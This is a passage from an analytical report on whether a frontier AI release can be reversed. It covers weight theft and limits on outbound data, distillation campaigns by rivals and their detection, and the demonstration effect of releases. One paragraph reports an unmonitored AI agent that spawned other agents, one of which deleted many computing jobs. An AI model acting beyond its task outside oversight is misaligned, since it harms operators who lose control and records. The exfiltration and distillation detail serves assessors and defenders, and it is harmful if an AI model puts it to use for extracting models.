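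Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic lists ten notable controls, including a second person's approval for access to weights, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, and hourly logins for staff with special privileges. The August report redacted its caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six. Hiding weak points from thieves is sensible, but customers and journalists can then confirm only that the controls exist. A regulator deciding whether a release is safe should ask for the unredacted version.

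A cautious assessor would assume that a leading state could obtain the weights of any frontier model hosted in 2026 if it made them a priority. It is less clear whether criminal gangs could, and the developer's precautions make a real difference to their chances.

### How long a copy takes to leave

One of those precautions works because frontier models are so large. If a developer limits how fast data can leave the network around its weights, a thief needs longer to get a full copy out, and the developer has longer to notice. For S bytes of weights and a limit of b bits per second, the time is

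t = 8S / b

because a byte is eight bits. Barnett's figure for the top open models, about one terabyte, is 8 trillion bits. Kimi K3, the open model from the previous section, is 1.56 terabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 1.56 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 days |
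| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 144 days |

Compression shortens all of these times.

The limit is useful only if the developer notices the traffic before t has passed. Suppose a copy starts leaving Alder's network on a Friday evening and nobody looks at the alerts until Monday morning, 60 hours later. At 100 megabits per second, the thief has the whole terabyte by Saturday. At 1 megabit per second, less than 3 per cent has left by Monday morning, and a model with 97 per cent of its weights missing doesn't work. A team that might need 30 days to detect and stop a leak would have to set the limit at about 3 megabits per second.

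Answers to customers must leave through the same network. A token of English text averages about four characters, or 32 bits, so 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A popular service might produce a million tokens a second, which takes 32 megabits per second. If outbound traffic were capped at that rate, a terabyte could leave in under three days. Pictures, audio and large files need far more bandwidth than text.

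This is probably why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that needn't disturb legitimate customers, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Both could be right about different services. A developer can set a low limit more easily for a research cluster, or for each small group of servers, than for a whole commercial service. But the limits add up, so ten groups of servers limited to 1 megabit per second each can together release a terabyte in about nine days.

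Anthropic includes limits on outgoing traffic among its ten controls, but it doesn't publish the rate. An assessor should ask for the rate, the total across every site with a full copy, and the longest time an alert has gone unanswered. They should also ask whether software or hardware enforces the limit, because an intruder who controls the software might be able to change it. RAND requires hardware enforcement from SL4 upwards.

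A network limit does not stop copies from leaving by other means. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, so the number of people with access to the weights also matters. RAND's experts disagreed about that number too, with some insisting on fewer than a few dozen people with authorised access and others calling such a small number unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests avoiding the dispute by letting people work with the model through software that never gives them the file.

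### A theft the developer doesn't know about

Publication is easy to assess because everyone can see that it happened. Theft is harder to notice because a thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the developer's service keeps running.

Anthropic's August report describes an employee whose use of AI the company wasn't logging. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm it, because no record of the agent's work exists. If an agent or a person had copied something from the cluster instead, no missing jobs would have prompted staff to investigate.

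In another case, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, a powerful model that the company had restricted to selected organisations. The access stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's own monitoring hadn't flagged the access, but the company closed it within 90 minutes of learning about it from a tip in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, though two weeks is long enough to copy out a terabyte at 10 megabits per second.

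A developer that discovers the theft can report it, change every password and look for the culprit, but withdrawing the hosted model would cut off paying customers without removing the thief's copy.

Whether a theft can be undone depends on whether the thief keeps the copy private. A state that stole a model to gain an advantage over rivals would have good reason not to share it. A criminal might want to sell it to a few buyers. While only a handful of people hold copies, police could seize their machines, or a government could press another government to give the copies up. If there were four copies and investigators had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each, they would destroy all four about 66 per cent of the time. Investigators lose that chance once someone posts the weights publicly, as happened with LLaMA.

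Even a successful seizure wouldn't prove that the last copy was gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and explains that even if a training run had tamper-proof logs, someone could have extracted the weights from the hardware in a way the logs missed. Monitoring a developer closely from now on wouldn't help if someone had already taken a copy. An investigator searching a suspect's servers has an even harder task, because the suspect decides which servers to disclose.

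A private theft is therefore best graded as reversible only for a short time, with great difficulty and no way to confirm the result. Because the first days matter most, a developer should decide before a release whom it would call, who has the authority to disconnect a data centre from the network, and how much service interruption it would accept on suspicion alone.

### Known thefts and leaks

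RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The first was LLaMA. The second was a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy. In both cases, the company had given the weights to outsiders, and one of them passed the files on without having to defeat the developer's security.

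No developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The public incidents of those years were of other kinds, such as the March 2026 leak of documents about Anthropic's Mythos before the model was announced. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reported that the documents described Mythos as the company's most capable model yet. Competitors could learn something about Anthropic's plans from the leak, but nobody obtained a working model from it.

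Thieves have taken secrets about how to build models. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff about the breach that April, but the public did not learn of it until the New York Times reported it in July 2024. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI.

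Algorithmic secrets are even harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a person can pass some of them on in a brief conversation or pick them up by glancing at a screen. Limiting outgoing data prevents neither. But a thief who has only the method must still pay to train a model, so the developer keeps some of its lead.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. A developer that discovers a theft may also prefer to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the smaller breach in 2023. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires companies to report stolen weights only if death or injury results. Anthropic's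 Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposed counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Such a rule would reveal more cases, but only those the developer had noticed.

A short calculation shows how far the silence should change an estimate. Let p be the chance, before considering the news, that someone has stolen a given model's weights, and d the chance that the public would have heard about it by now. If no report has appeared, the chance of a theft becomes

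p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

As an illustration, suppose p is 20 per cent, and d is 10 per cent for a theft by a state that keeps the copy to itself and 90 per cent for a theft by someone who posts the weights online. The estimate then falls from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent for the state theft and about 2 per cent for the public leak. With inputs like these, an assessor who has seen no stolen copy online can mostly rule out a public leak but should barely lower the estimate for a quiet theft.

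## Model outputs: estimating what rivals can train on

A rival without access to a model's weights can still acquire some of its capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict competitors from distilling theirs.

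### How a student learns from a teacher

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, and company and government documents. One project in it, by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024, is small enough to show the whole process:

1. Choose tasks. The student's developer writes or gathers prompts that call for the skill it wants. Good prompts are scarce, so Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, count an attacker's supply of distinct prompts separately from the number of requests it can make.
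2. Collect answers. The Shanghai team selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it replies.
3. Filter and prepare the answers. Developers usually throw out wrong or repetitive ones, for instance by running the code or checking the arithmetic. The Shanghai team also translated its selection with another OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages.
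4. Train the student. The team trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, further on those examples.

In the last step the student gets a prompt x and the teacher's answer, a sequence of tokens y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>n</sub>. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower

L = −Σ log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, and the sum runs over the whole answer. As L falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. This step needs no access to the teacher.

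If the teacher shows its reasoning, a rival can train the student on that as well as on the final answers. Libon and colleagues consider reasoning an especially rich source because the student learns how to break a problem down. A rival can also use the teacher as a grader, in which case the student doesn't need to see model answers. The student writes its own attempts, the teacher scores them against a rubric, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

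### What remains after the API closes

Withdrawing the teacher model does the most damage to a rival that uses it as a grader, because the student model keeps producing new attempts that need scores. Closing the API would interrupt that training unless the rival had already trained its own grader on saved scores.

The rival keeps the answers and reasoning as ordinary text. Sixteen million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at about four characters a token, come to 128 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The rival can train both this year's model and next year's on the same file. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power want to use the result of an expensive query more than once.

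The student model also remains. Its developer could go back to a version saved before the training, but has no reason to. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that students are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Students can also end up with people the teacher's developer would never have chosen to supply. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found Chinese military researchers training systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

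If a rival trains a model on a hosted model's outputs and publishes the weights, whatever the new model learned from those outputs becomes as hard to recall as any other download. The small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 are an example of published weights from a model trained this way. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on data from R1, and R1's terms allowed others to do the same.

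Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights, but they don't stop rivals from collecting a model's answers, which the developer sends out deliberately. Spread over 90 days, 32 billion tokens is about 4,100 tokens a second, or 0.13 megabits per second, well under even a limit of 1 megabit per second.

The host can quickly stop the collection of its model's answers without anyone else's help, so collection is reversible. It is practically impossible to take back answers already collected or student models already trained on them.

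### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had high confidence that three Chinese developers were responsible, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
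| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; marks against a rubric; replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; use and coordination of tools |

DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total, but its requests included some of the most useful kinds. It had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished reply. An assessor who only counted exchanges would underrate that campaign.

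Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a developer finds a dangerous ability a week after release, a competitor may already have collected six days of the model's answers.

The same month, OpenAI and Google reported attempts to extract their own models' abilities, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. In September Jayaprakash (2026) reported for Reuters that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three firms. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *偷把用户请求转接Claude* (2026) that Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same three months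 and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Only one of the distillation cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved the company's strongest class of models, Fable and Mythos.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, shown the customers Claude's replies and kept exchanges for training. Withdrawing Claude would immediately cut off new replies, but it wouldn't affect a model already trained on the saved exchanges.

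The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek has inconsistent dates. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later models but not for the original R1. The agencies also infer that distillation is the "core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort but don't show how much the student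 models improved.

Anthropic's figures are more precise, but they come from logs that outsiders can't inspect. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China.

Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September claims and DeepSeek didn't answer, 林 notes, citing Bloomberg. The Chinese foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic partly agrees. Its head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that the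 company uses distillation to improve its own models but objects to competitors doing it without permission.

At talks in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no commitments. China's internet regulator has since opened an investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation concerns sensitive Chinese user data reaching Claude, so it may not discourage distillation.

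### How much of the narrowed gap distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows that it is hard for outsiders to establish whether a rival trained on a model's outputs. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology by distilling models such as Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable was released on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called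 the accusation reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5, because nobody trains 2.8 trillion weights from scratch in two weeks. But a developer can add new examples to the last stage of training within days. The window may have been longer than two weeks, since Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June. Older Claude models were also on sale throughout K3's development.

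The amounts of text give a rough check. The first stage of training a frontier model typically uses more than ten trillion tokens, and 32 billion is about 0.3 per cent of ten trillion, so purchased answers can't have supplied most of what such a model knows. They could have supplied much of its skill at coding and using tools, which developers add in later stages with far less text. Anthropic says these skills were the target of the campaigns. The "main reason" claim is therefore hard to believe for the models as a whole but plausible for agentic coding. Kratsios himself wrote in April that the copies don't replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

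A direct test would be to train the same student model twice, once with the teacher model's answers and once without. Moonshot published this kind of comparison for the hacking material it removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of the accused firms appears to have published one for distilled data.

### An experiment on what gets across

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small public model with 0.6 billion parameters. The team created a teacher by training the model further on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0 to 44.6 per cent. They treated the 40.6-point gain as the teacher's private capability, meaning a skill that the public model lacked. Every student began from that same public model.

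The team then varied what the students could see. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has 151,936 entries in this case, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. Some APIs show customers the scores of the top few candidates. The researchers compared access to those top scores, access to the full set, and access to written answers. They measured recovery as

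R = (S − B) / (T − B)

where S, B and T are the accuracies of the student, the starting model and the teacher. All results are averages over three runs.

| What the student learned from | Accuracy | Private capability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores only | 8.8% | 12% |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 written answers with working | 43.0% | 96% |

For the written answers, R is (43.0 − 4.0) / (44.6 − 4.0), or 0.96.

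The 12 per cent overstates the teacher's contribution, because a student that trained on Wikipedia text with no teacher reached 7.4 per cent accuracy, which counts as a recovery of 8 per cent. More surprisingly, the students with access to all the scores matched the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text almost perfectly but recovered only a little over half of the skill. They had learned what the teacher would predict at points in a question, but they had never seen it work through a solution. A provider that hides the scores therefore still gives away the best training data, which is the written answers that every paying customer receives.

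The percentages don't carry over to frontier systems. Teacher and student had the same design and starting weights, and the teacher had learned its skill from only 7,473 examples, so it had little skill to pass on. On programming problems, the top scores alone recovered 46 per cent, the full scores 44 per cent and written answers 100 per cent, so hiding scores made almost no difference. In another test, where the teacher was nearly three times the student's size, the methods that used top scores did no better than training without a teacher. However, that test compared probabilities rather than skill.

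Nie and colleagues leave recovery between models of different sizes and families as an open question. A frontier developer's competitor would start from a different model and be interested in tasks that take hours, so an assessor should treat 96 per cent as close to the best case for a rival copying one narrow skill.

### What 16 million answers cost

If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report produced 2,000 tokens of output, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at $15 per million. Both the length and the price are assumptions, because Anthropic published neither. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the cost would be $2.4 million. Under the original assumptions, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would cost about $4.5 million.

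The calculation covers only output. Providers also charge for input, which can cost more than the output when a coding agent rereads long files at every step. Resellers add fees or offer discounts, and the American agencies say Chinese companies saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams. The calculation also leaves out the work of writing prompts and checking answers. The largest omission is the cost of the student model, since the rival needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on.

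So $480,000 is the price of improving a model the rival already has. A group without one could download open weights such as K3's and improve those, which makes distillation more worrying now than when few good open models existed.

The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But buying all 16 million answers would have added less than 9 per cent to that figure, and Anthropic attributed under 1 per cent of them to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek saved a lot of money through distillation, it did so mainly by not having to work out how to produce such answers itself.

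### What slows collection, and what it costs honest users

Providers try to detect distillation from patterns across many accounts. Anthropic looks for heavy traffic aimed at a few skills, repetitive prompts and signs of coordination between accounts. It caught MiniMax mid-campaign this way, but a provider usually has to answer many requests before a pattern appears. Lawfare mentions a Google case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. The Shanghai team needed about 5,000 answers, which a busy software company might request in a day.

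Attempts to detect distillers also flag honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 3,500 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the distillers but wrongly flags one honest account in 200. It will flag 3,150 distillers and about 4,980 honest customers. The agencies advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, but a hospital with a backlog of records to sort would look the same. They also want providers to share information, because distillers spread their requests over several companies. Sharing should improve detection but would reduce customers' privacy to some extent.

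Identity checks are meant to stop the accounts from being opened. Anthropic tightened them for education, security research and start-up programmes, which it says fraudsters exploited most. It hasn't published a before-and-after comparison, and the volumes it reported for the summer were much larger than February's. When it bans an account, resellers open another. The checks are a nuisance for students and small firms with few documents, and they do little if the requests come from a competitor's real customers.

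Hiding a model's reasoning deprives rivals of some of the best training material. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, and Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Nie's results give some reason to expect this to help, since worked solutions taught the students far more than scores did. But an answer to a maths or coding problem usually includes some steps, and a customer can ask for an explanation. Implementation errors can also weaken the protection. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports one such flaw at OpenAI. Hiding the reasoning also takes away one way for honest users to check how the model reached a conclusion, which matters most when the conclusion is wrong.

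Some researchers alter a model's answers to make them less useful for training other models. One method, antidistillation sampling, uses a small stand-in for the student model to estimate which tokens would harm the real student's training, and makes the teacher model more likely to choose them. In tests on GSM8K, it cut students' accuracy by about 40 per cent but also cut the teacher's by 20 per cent, and few customers would pay for a model that much worse.

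The protection was also weaker than those tests suggested. The original evaluation assumed that an attacker would ask each question once and train on the unedited answers. Libon and colleagues let the attacker clean up the same answers before training, with no extra requests, and the student model's accuracy rose significantly. They warn that a defence tested only against a passive attacker can give a false sense of security, including to regulators who rely on it.

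The agencies recommend altering answers subtly, and only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but it makes detection errors more harmful than banning accounts would, because someone who is banned can at least appeal. In the example above, 4,980 honest accounts would receive worse answers without knowing it, and some of their users might deploy faulty code.

### What an assessor should measure

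An assessor with access to the host's logs should begin with the capability that might prompt a withdrawal, because most of the traffic will have nothing to do with it. For that capability, the assessor needs:

- the number of answers that went to suspected distillers, grouped by the organisation likely to be behind them, since counts per account make a campaign look small;
- the number of distinct prompts among them, because a thousand answers to one question teach less than one answer to each of a thousand;
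- the share that contained reasoning or marks;
- the time from the first suspicious request to the block, and how many answers went out in between.

These numbers are minimums, because the host can count only the collection it has noticed. They also don't show how much a student would learn. Measuring that takes an experiment like Nie's with more realistic models. The host can train an open model similar to the rival's on a sample of the host's own answers and measure R. It should also train a second copy of the original open model on the same amount of public material as a control.

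Suppose Alder's hosted coding model solves 60 per cent of a set of security tasks and the open model solves 10 per cent. After training on 5,000 of Alder's answers, the open model solves 30 per cent, a recovery of 40 per cent of the gap between the two models. The control, trained only on public material, solves 15 per cent, a recovery of 10 per cent. Alder's answers therefore account for about 30 per cent of the gap, and a rival with 5,000 answers would still have 60 per cent of it to close.

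Alder should repeat the test with 500 and 50,000 answers, on secure machines, and delete the student models afterwards. If recovery is still rising steeply at 50,000 and a rival appears from the logs to have 5,000, closing the API this week would stop that rival from learning a good deal more. If recovery levels off at 5,000, the rival already has most of what it can learn this way, and Alder would have to justify withdrawal by the harm it prevents among other users.

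## Demonstrated results: judging what a release teaches rivals

Releasing a model shows competitors that such a model is possible, even if they never see its weights or train on its answers. This is called the demonstration effect. If the developer ends the service the next day, competitors will still know what the model did. How much that helps them depends on what they knew before, so an assessor has to work out which facts were new to them.

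### Four lessons in one release

The most basic thing rivals learn from a release is that a goal is within reach. Their managers can stop debating whether a project could work and start debating who should run it. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how other developers caught up with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something similar, but Cottier thinks they hadn't realized that such models were useful and would predictably improve with size. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months.

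A release can also narrow a rival's search for a method. Suppose a laboratory has four plausible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes three months to try. If it tries them one at a time in random order, it needs 7.5 months on average to finish the one that works. If a competitor's announcement reveals which approach worked, it needs three months and can move its staff off the others.

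A published score gives rivals a target. They can run the same test on a half-finished model, see how far behind they are and decide whether to continue developing it. In July 2026 Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that five models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the easier schemes in it, and any developer can now compare its own model with those figures.

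Finally, a release makes it easier for rivals' staff to get funding. An engineer who wants $10 million worth of chips can point to a competitor's product instead of a forecast. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that his colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 added an organisational push.

This last effect is partly reversible, because a board can cut a budget back if the project disappoints. The other three are practically impossible to reverse unless the original result turns out to be false.

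Few organisations can act on what a release teaches them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who are capable enough to apply published research but not to have discovered it themselves. The paper is about the misuse of research, but the idea also applies to competition. A criminal gang that hears about a model's hacking skills can't train such a model, and a developer that already has the same result learns nothing. The demonstration effect therefore mostly concerns rich companies and states that have chips and engineers but haven't yet committed them.

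As training costs fall, developers that couldn't afford to act on a demonstration in its first year may be able to in its third. Meta took 23 months to complete the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. Cottier estimates that Meta's final training run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of what OpenAI had paid, partly because chips had improved.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Both models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and at first sight DeepSeek seems to have just followed OpenAI's example.

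*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's reasoning. It includes graphs showing that scores rose steadily as OpenAI spent more computing power on this training, and also rose when the model had longer to think. It also includes several examples of o1-preview's reasoning and scores on well-known tests. OpenAI didn't reveal the algorithm, the reward, the training data or the size of the model. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

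So a rival learned that the goal was reachable, roughly where to look for a method, and what score to beat. The graphs were also a good argument for a bigger budget, since they showed that more spending improved results.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, later published many of the details that OpenAI had kept back, as they applied to DeepSeek's own model. The central procedure is short:

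1. Give the model a maths or programming problem with an answer that a computer can check, and have it write 16 attempts.
2. Reward each attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning in the required format.
3. Compare each attempt with the rest of its group. An attempt with reward r gets an advantage A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

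If four of the 16 attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare, so the model learns most from hard problems that it occasionally solves.

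DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of this, with 32 problems in each. This produced R1-Zero, which had no worked examples of reasoning to copy during this stage. Its score on AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | Codeforces programming rating |
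|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI's earlier model) | 9.3% | 808 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 1,258 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 1,673 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 |

Each company tested its own models. DeepSeek's choice of tests is some evidence that OpenAI had set the target, although both were already popular.

The case that o1 caused R1 is weaker than the dates suggest. DeepSeek published GRPO, the algorithm in the list above, in February 2024, seven months before o1. By November 2024 it was offering a preview of a reasoning model. Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Either several Chinese developers were working on reasoning models before o1, or they all reacted to it at the same speed.

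DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's outputs, as the American agencies allege in their joint advisory. Guo and colleagues write that they didn't intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models in the last stage of training their base model. But they acknowledge that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers from those models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them.

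Isolating the effect of o1's demonstration would require knowing what DeepSeek was planning on 11 September 2024, the day before OpenAI released o1-preview. Most likely, o1 confirmed a direction DeepSeek was already exploring and led DeepSeek to put more people and chips on it. But the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 don't measure how much time o1 saved, which could have been a year or almost nothing.

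### Whether an announcement is enough

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of how announcements affect rivals, because Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but let only selected organisations use it. According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Chinese security company 360 presented tools on 24 June that it said matched Mythos, which it called a strategic capability that China couldn't do without. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon. In Tokyo, Sakana AI launched a model called Fugu, which it also claimed matched Anthropic's best.

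The Chinese government was paying attention too. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private fear in August of a closed model that China could not access. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure.

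These people were reacting to a model they couldn't use, so the announcement alone changed what rivals said they wanted. It probably also helped rivals get money, since a minister's warning can support a request for a state grant.

There is much less evidence that it made anyone build faster. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos*, notes that verification of 360's claim remained unclear. A company can also relabel a product it was already developing. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) places the launches two weeks after American export controls cut off Anthropic's best models for everyone outside the United States. Customers who lost access would have wanted replacements whether or not the release of those models taught rivals anything.

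Chinese models became much better at hacking that year, as Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro show. But part of the gain could be due to distillation from Claude, which Anthropic alleges, and part to ordinary progress.

General access probably makes a demonstration more convincing, because an announcement from a company with something to sell is easier to doubt than results from outsiders. Public excitement about GPT-3 took off some weeks after the paper came out, when outsiders began posting what they had made with OpenAI's API. Restricting access may therefore weaken a demonstration, but the Mythos case suggests that developers shouldn't count on it to prevent one.

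### What the first atomic bombs told other countries

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed the world that an atomic bomb could be built. At the time, British intelligence was holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations. Jeremy Bernstein published the transcripts with a commentary in *Hitler's Uranium Club*. When the scientists heard the news, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that it was an atomic bomb, and talked of needing about a ton of the rare form of uranium. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture on how such a bomb could work, and estimated the uranium needed in kilograms. He had learned little from the radio and newspapers beyond the fact that the bomb existed and how powerful it was, but that was enough for him to realize that his earlier reasoning must contain a mistake.

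The Soviet Union could do more with the news of Hiroshima. It had been running a modest atomic bomb project since 1943, the historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb*, and two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin put a special committee with sweeping powers in charge of it. The American government had already published the Smyth Report, an official history that described which ways of producing bomb material had worked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

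Like the R1 case, this one doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstration. The Soviet project was already under way, and spies including Klaus Fuchs had supplied so much detail that the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. Stalin's decision in August 1945 is the best evidence of what Hiroshima itself changed, and it concerned priority and resources more than physics.

The comparison with AI fails in important ways. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed four years to make a bomb, because it had to find uranium and build reactors. An AI developer that already has a large data centre can start trying to match a rival's result the next day. Hiroshima also left no doubt that the bomb worked, but a reported test score can overstate a model's ability, because a company can train the model for that particular test.

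The effect on defence is also different. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that blueprints for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker. Knowing that a model can find software flaws does help defenders, who can look for the same flaws and fix them. But they warn that many harmful uses of AI exploit habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

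### A broken signature scheme stays broken
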